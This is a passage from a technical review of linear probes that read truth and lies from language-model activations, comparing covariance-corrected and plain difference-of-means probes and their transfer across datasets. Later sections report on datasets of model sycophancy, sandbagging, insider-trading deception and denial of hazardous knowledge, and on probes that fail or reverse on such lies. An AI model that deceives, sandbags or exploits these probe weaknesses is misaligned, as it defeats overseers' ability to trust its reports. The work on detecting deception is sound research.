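Robust estimates replace means with medians or trimmed means, and give less weight to examples far from the centre when computing Σ. Many robust covariance estimators need more examples than dimensions, so they are practical only after projecting the activations onto fewer directions. Dividing each centred activation by its length before computing Σ takes less computation and gives every example equal weight. This preserves the axes of an elliptical cloud but distorts the variances along them.

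### How Gaussian activations are

Recent measurements are mixed. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that hidden states mostly have a single peak and are roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. In *RDQ*, Singh (2026) applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to LLaMA-3-8B and reports that 27 of 32 layers were not Gaussian, including one with two peaks. The paper also lists six layers that passed, which adds up to 33, so the count is slightly off. With enough data, such a test also rejects distributions that are close enough to Gaussian for a probe.

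The result also depends on where in the network one measures. *Sliding Networks* (2026) found a typical excess kurtosis of −0.1 in the residual stream after the first block of a trained model, but between 29 and 79 inside that block's feedforward layer. The residual stream need not be the Gaussian part, however. According to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), mixing many coordinates makes activations more Gaussian, but adding each layer's output to the stream preserves heavy tails.

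*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the lengths of activation vectors in seven models, with dimension d ranging from 2,304 to 8,192. The relative variation in length shrank roughly as 1/√d, as it would for a Gaussian with independent coordinates. But many other distributions have this property, including one in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 with some noise.

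None of these studies tests LDA's assumption, which concerns how the activations of one class are distributed across many statements. *Sliding Networks*, for instance, looked at how the coordinates are distributed within a single vector. Either distribution can look Gaussian when the other does not. If every activation equals tθ and the entries of θ follow a bell curve, each vector looks Gaussian, but each class is a single point. If every coordinate is Gaussian across statements but the variances differ between coordinates, the coordinates of one vector look heavy-tailed.

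*Semantic Volume* (2025) uses a more relevant test. If x is Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared distance (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. With a threshold of 0.8 for good agreement with that distribution, 90.5% of cases passed on a dataset of queries and 71.4% on a dataset of responses. The test used text embeddings reduced by principal component analysis, not residual-stream activations of true and false statements.

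For a linear probe, it is enough to examine the scores. They can be close to Gaussian within each class even if the activations are not, because a weighted sum of many coordinates tends to smooth out the shapes of their individual distributions.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class model has no class for a statement like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names an invented city and country. The statement's activation still gets a score, which the formula converts into a probability that the statement is true.

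Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on such statements in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote three datasets, about cities, medicines and word definitions, and made the "neither" statements from invented names. Despite its name, their "mean-difference" probe uses the corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ. They trained it only on true and false statements.

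To let this probe answer "neither", they added conformal prediction, which rejects a label if a statement's score would be among the most extreme 10% when compared with calibration statements that have that label. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives that label, and otherwise it answers "neither". A very high score always counts as a good fit for "true", so the method can recognise a "neither" statement only if its score falls between those of the two classes. On Llama-3-8B, most of the "neither" statements about cities scored like confidently true or false ones.

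Their own probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), trains on all three classes and uses every token. For each class, it first fits a support vector machine to whole sentences, assuming that at least one token carries the signal. It then relabels the tokens, marking as positive only high-scoring ones in the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A second support vector machine trains on these new labels, and a softmax function converts the scores for the three classes into probabilities.

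The table compares the probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Each figure is an average over the 16 models, using the best layer for each. The three-class probe must predict a class for every input.

| Dataset | Corrected mean-difference probe | Three-class probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Medicines | 0.55 | 0.79 |
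| Word definitions | 0.41 | 0.87 |

The comparison favours the three-class probe because it trained on "neither" statements and the mean-difference probe did not. Conformal prediction also rejects the correct label for about 10% of true and false statements by design. Most of the advantage seems to come from the third class rather than from using every token, because an ordinary three-class support vector machine did about as well on the last token alone.

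LDA can handle a third class too. It gives each class k the score

μₖᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ,

where πₖ is the share of class k, and picks the class with the highest score. This needs one more mean and the same covariance matrix. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not include this version, so their results count against using two classes, but not against the shared-covariance model.

They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis, because the directions for "true against the rest" and "false against the rest" were far from opposite. A third class would produce this result even if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. Suppose the classes are equal in size, with the true mean at θ, the false mean at −θ and the "neither" mean at η, perpendicular to θ. The difference between a class mean and the mean of the rest is then 1.5θ − 0.5η for "true" and −1.5θ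 − 0.5η for "false". If η is three times as long as θ, these two differences are perpendicular, although the true and false means are exact opposites.

In a steering test by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, the mean-difference direction had the weakest effect, with a standardised effect of 0.16 compared with 0.44 for the three-class probe. They pushed activations just before the end of a claim and compared how much the log-probability changed for the correct ending and for a random one. The result seems to conflict with the earlier steering results for Δμ, but the test is a weak comparison. It takes the absolute value of the effect, so a push that makes the correct ending less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. The mean-difference probe was also trained on the last token of complete statements, but the push came earlier. The size of the push depended on the spread of each probe's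 scores, without controlling for side effects.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge a limitation of the "neither" class. It uses invented names to stand in for facts that a model doesn't know, so a probe might just recognise unfamiliar names. The results may not carry over to disputed claims or to real but obscure cities.

### Checking the shape of a class

The following checks use statements that played no part in fitting the probe.

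1. **Score histograms.** Plot the scores of each class, then plot them again for each known subgroup, such as affirmative and negated statements or different topics. The second step is essential, because two equal Gaussian clusters merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the polarity example, each class would show a single broad peak along θG, even though polarity causes most of the errors. The excess kurtosis would be −0.5, which is hard to distinguish from 0 with 200 statements per class, since its standard error is then about 0.35.

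2. **Cluster checks.** Project each class onto a few dozen directions, fit one Gaussian and then a mixture of two, and compare how well they predict held-out activations. If two fit better, look for what the statements in each cluster have in common. The directions should include Δμ and the differences between known subgroups, because the leading principal components can miss the relevant clusters. Bürger and colleagues found that the two main truth-related components accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. To check for heavy tails, compare the squared distances from the class mean with the chi-square distribution.

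3. **Calibration curves.** Sort the statements into groups by predicted probability and plot the share of true statements in each group. For a calibrated probe, the two numbers agree. With 100 statements in a group, the observed share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A quicker check is to fit a logistic regression to the log-odds, which should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Using the fitted slope and intercept corrects probabilities that are uniformly too extreme, but it can't reproduce the flat section in the exponential example. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, can.

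4. **Calibration within subgroups.** Repeat the third check for each subgroup, because errors can cancel in the pooled data. In the polarity example, half of all statements with a score of 0 along θG are true. But only 5% of the affirmative ones are true, compared with 95% of the negated ones.

5. **Statements without a truth value.** Score some questions and some claims about invented names. If many get a confident "true" or "false", the probe needs a third class. A probability near 0.5 is also ambiguous. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, it may mean that the language model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate the classes.

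## Using a probe on data with a different covariance

The checks so far use data from the same source as the training set, but in practice a probe often has to work on other text, where activations may spread differently around their class means. Suppose Δμ stays the same but the within-class covariance, averaged over the two classes, changes from Σ to Σ′. The earlier AUROC formula for Gaussian classes then uses Σ′ instead of Σ. The corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ maximizes AUROC under Σ, but not necessarily under Σ′.

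### How the correction can backfire

Marks and Tegmark dropped the covariance correction on new datasets because other data may vary much more along directions that hardly vary in training, and the inverse covariance magnifies those directions most. If a direction has a variance of 0.01 in training and 1 elsewhere, its contribution to the variance of the score grows a hundredfold. The same growth occurs with the plain difference of means, but there the contribution was tiny to begin with.

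In the two-dimensional example from the background section, the clouds slope downwards, with a covariance of −0.30, and the corrected direction, (1, 2), lies only 9° from the axis along which they vary least. The table gives the AUROC on four new datasets with the same class means.

| New data | Difference of means | Corrected with training covariance | Corrected with new covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
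| Same as training | 0.98 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| All standard deviations doubled | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clouds slope upwards (covariance +0.30) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.9995 |
| x₂ uncorrelated with x₁, variance 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

When the slope reverses, adding 2x₂ to the score amplifies the deviation in x₁ instead of cancelling it. With a cut at the midpoint, the corrected probe's error rate rises from 1% to 19%, while the difference-of-means probe's stays at 7%. Doubling the spread in every direction raises both probes' error rates but does not change which one is better.

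A change of covariance alone cannot push either probe's AUROC below 0.5. The gap between the two classes' average scores is ‖Δμ‖² for the plain probe and D² for the corrected one, and both are positive for any Σ′. If a probe's AUROC falls below 0.5 on the new data, the difference of means must have changed as well.

If the difference of means does change, the correction can help. In the earlier example with a confound, a feature f at 60° to truth was higher on average for true statements and had a within-class variance of 9. If f is instead lower for true statements in the new data, by the same amount, and Σ is unchanged, the plain direction θt + θf is perpendicular to the new difference of means, 2(θt − θf), so its AUROC is 0.5. The corrected direction still reaches 0.83, because the correction had already removed most of f.

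*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) argues for this benefit. It also includes a proof that shows how whitening can remove useful information when examples are scarce. If n centred activations span n − 1 dimensions, whitening them with their own total covariance makes them all equally distant from each other, which erases any information about which statements were similar. Keeping the correction on new data is risky if irrelevant features vary more or in different combinations, but useful if they keep their spread and lose their link with the label.

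### Early transfer results

Marks and Tegmark did not test their rule, because they never applied the corrected formula to a new dataset. They compared the plain mass-mean probe with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from unlabeled pairs of opposite statements. In LLaMA-2-7B, the mass-mean probe transferred less accurately than the other two. In the 13B and 70B models, it did about as well.

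In these larger models, size and training data mattered more than the type of probe. In both, every method trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements was over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Adding negated statements to the city data improved transfer, mostly to negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also improved average accuracy on the other datasets, although few of them resemble number comparisons. This fits the earlier explanation that combining opposite statements cancels confounds in Δμ itself.

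Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a similar pattern with mass-mean, logistic, support vector and neural-network probes. They trained on affirmative statements about six topics and tested on the negations, where the polarity effect described by Bürger and colleagues can reverse a probe's predictions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe only had to beat chance. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the differences between probes were negligible.

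Neither probe is consistently better in other comparisons. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), logistic regression beat the mass-mean probe on familiar data and on new domains, but the mass-mean probe did slightly better on new tasks. The logistic probe's average fell from 79% on familiar data to 71% on new domains and 69% on new tasks, so the shift in data affected performance more than the choice of probe did.

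*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook style and tested them in other styles. Logistic regression and the difference of means performed similarly except on clinical notes written in telegraphic shorthand, where the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.070 AUROC on average. The paper suggests that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe rely too much on the textbook data. This seems unlikely, because the penalty moves a logistic probe towards the difference of means. The result would be better explained if the logistic probe implicitly corrected for the covariance of the textbook data and this correction no longer suited the notes.

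On familiar data, the correction can help more than that. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) trained probes on 400 examples in 2,048–2,560 dimensions. LDA beat the difference of means by 0.117 AUROC on 22 hard cases but by only 0.002 on 54 easy ones.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between ten datasets. Five cover basic kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Another consists of sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie. The last three cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

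The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with activations averaged over the response at layer 33. Ying and colleagues repeated key results on Llama and Qwen models with 3–14 billion parameters. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on one of the five basic kinds transferred well to the others, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, for example. But these probes reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the basic kinds. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so one direction can work across these datasets even though training on one dataset doesn't find it.

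In Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the basic kinds other than ethical truth transferred better to sycophantic lies before chat training. They reached 0.74 in both base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a corresponding drop only when the probes were trained with a much stronger L2 penalty. The penalty determines how close the probe's direction is to Δμ, so the apparent effect of chat training depends partly on the choice of probe.

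Ying and colleagues chose their probe by comparing the average AUROC of the difference of means, LDA and logistic regression across the basic kinds of truth. Logistic regression scored highest, and they then selected a weak penalty for it. This result counts against the view that the uncorrected difference of means always transfers best. But logistic regression had an advantage, because they had already used it to pick the five candidate layers. LDA was also at a disadvantage, since most of the kinds had only about 1,200 statements for 8,192 dimensions.

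### The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation between scores

Ying and colleagues also looked for a geometric measure that predicts transfer. Let w_A be a probe trained on one dataset and w_B a probe trained on the test dataset, whose total covariance is Σ_test. Their Mahalanobis cosine is

w_AᵀΣ_test w_B / √(w_AᵀΣ_test w_A · w_BᵀΣ_test w_B).

Across pairs of datasets, it predicted the AUROC of w_A on the test data with R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

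The Mahalanobis cosine is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the scores w_Aᵀx and w_Bᵀx have variances w_AᵀΣ_test w_A and w_BᵀΣ_test w_B and covariance w_AᵀΣ_test w_B. It can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the weights differ only on the coordinate that hardly varies.

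The link with AUROC follows from the earlier result for least squares. If w_B is the LDA direction for the test data, Σ_test w_B is a multiple of the test data's difference of means. The covariance between the two scores is then proportional to the gap that w_A produces between the classes, which gives

corr(score A, score B) = corr(score A, label) / corr(score B, label).

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove an equivalent formula. They show that for balanced Gaussian classes and a nearly perfect reference probe, the AUROC is close to 0.5 plus 0.56 times the Mahalanobis cosine. They tested three models, several layers, and other tasks such as classifying gender. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was between 0.94 and 0.99 in all eight conditions, while R² for the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

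R² depends on the choice of covariance and reference probe. In the original setting, it fell from 0.98 to 0.83 with the within-class covariance, to 0.79 with a difference-of-means reference, and to 0.44 with a diagonal covariance. The drop to 0.83 occurs because the within-class version is proportional to the separation between the classes, and AUROC is an S-shaped function of that separation.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because the reference probe nearly reproduces the labels of the half of the target data it was trained on. The estimates of D for the target tasks range from 22 to 2,725, and even D = 22 would mean practically no errors. Such values are a sign of overfitting, since each covariance has thousands of dimensions and was estimated from at most about 2,000 examples. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore in effect the correlation between the old probe's scores and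 the labels in the training half, so it predicts the AUROC in the other half. The cosine explains why probes with very different weights can agree, but computing it requires target labels, and with those one can measure the AUROC directly.

### Are truth directions orthogonal across tasks?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes on seven question-answering datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, to detect whether a model's answer was correct. Probes for factual recall transferred to one another's datasets, but in most other pairings the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target task. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, and Azizian and colleagues concluded that the truth directions are largely orthogonal.

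The cosines are weak evidence for this. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 is a substantial overlap. The ordinary cosine also gives full weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, and here it explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines, at most 0.31 between directions from three benchmarks in five models, but its claim of orthogonality has the same weakness.

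Azizian and colleagues offer two further geometric arguments. Probes with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, used nearly disjoint sets of coordinates for different tasks. But when several coordinates carry similar information, an L1 penalty tends to keep only some of them, so probes with different coordinates can still produce similar scores. They also found that adding the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training on all tasks together, and argued that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But directions that overlap positively would reinforce one another.

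The transfer failures do not depend on any cosine. Training on six tasks did not produce a good probe for the seventh, whether the probe was linear, a combination of the six task-specific probes, or a larger network with 16 expert modules. The Mahalanobis cosine would restate these failures without explaining them, because an AUROC near 0.5 already implies a correlation near zero with an accurate probe for the target task.

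The model may have a shared truth direction even if two probes are uncorrelated, because training on a single task may miss it. A probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven probes each trained on one task. Either a shared direction or a sum of unrelated directions that barely affect one another's scores could explain this result.

Thresholds transferred poorly too. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The default threshold accepted 34% of them on average, and 69% at the 80th percentile of runs. A conformal method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it also accepted only 24% of correct answers.

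### Lies that reverse the probe

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several probes on four kinds of lies. In the "convincing game", the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In "gender secret", it denies knowing the user's gender. In the other two datasets, which involve hazardous knowledge, the model either picks an answer it believes is wrong or denies knowing an answer it knows. The training data for the probes consisted of other lies, including 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

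The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. Truth2D, like TTPD, uses one direction for truth and one for polarity. INLP repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds.

| Kind of lie | Logistic regression | Mass-mean, uncorrected | Truth2D | INLP | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
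| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| Wrong hazardous answer | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Denied hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The mass-mean probe has the lowest average, but it trails logistic regression only because of the convincing game. On the other three datasets, both average about 0.37. Still, the uncorrected direction clearly transferred worse on the convincing game. The same was true in Gemma-2-27B, where the mass-mean probe scored 0.53 on that dataset and logistic regression scored 0.67. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the corrected mass-mean probe.

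The AUROCs near 0.14 mean that the difference of means, measured along the probe, has the opposite sign in the new data. Reversing the probe would give about 0.86, but some target labels are needed to know that it should be reversed. The lies remain detectable, since a logistic probe trained on half of the target data reached 0.94–0.95 on the other half. That probe used activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive, so the results are only roughly comparable.

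The experiment's design also introduces a covariance shift. Moustafa and colleagues trained on activations of single tokens but tested on averages over whole responses. Averaging removes much of the variation between tokens, so a covariance matrix from the training data would describe variation that is mostly absent at test time.

### Which covariance to use

If the target data are labelled, it is best to estimate both Δμ and Σ from them and to set the ridge penalty on held-out target examples. If only a few labels are available, Δμ can be estimated from the labelled examples and the total covariance from unlabelled target examples. The total covariance can replace the within-class covariance because the two give the same probe direction when both come from the same data and are invertible. Even a few dozen labels would usually reveal a probe as badly reversed as the ones above.

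If the target data are unlabelled, one can still correct the training Δμ using the target's total covariance. This gives the best direction for the target if its difference of means is parallel to the training Δμ, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose that the target's within-class covariance is spherical with variance 1, and that its class means are 4 apart in a direction 30° from the training Δμ. The uncorrected training direction has an AUROC of 0.99. The total variance along the axis that separates the target classes is 5 instead of 1, so the correction shrinks the probe's component along that axis, and the AUROC falls to 0.82. Without labels, one cannot measure this angle directly, so the uncorrected direction, or a ridge direction with a large λ, is the safer default.

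If the data the probe will be used on is unknown, the training data should include several datasets, including opposites such as statements and their negations. Averaging their within-class covariances avoids large weights on directions that have low variance in only one dataset. In the two-dimensional example, averaging the downward- and upward-sloping covariances removes the correlation, and the corrected direction becomes the difference of means. The choice of λ, including the option of no correction, should be based on AUROC on whole datasets left out of training, because random held-out examples from the training datasets would favour too much correction.

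Selecting a subspace is an alternative to reweighting every direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, projected Llama-3.1-8B activations onto a few principal components of the training data. With the right components, probes performed nearly as well on three deception datasets as probes trained on the target data. To choose components without target labels, they had a language model judge whether the texts that activate each component most and least suggest a general contrast between honesty and deception. This closed 78% of the gap to the best selection on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.
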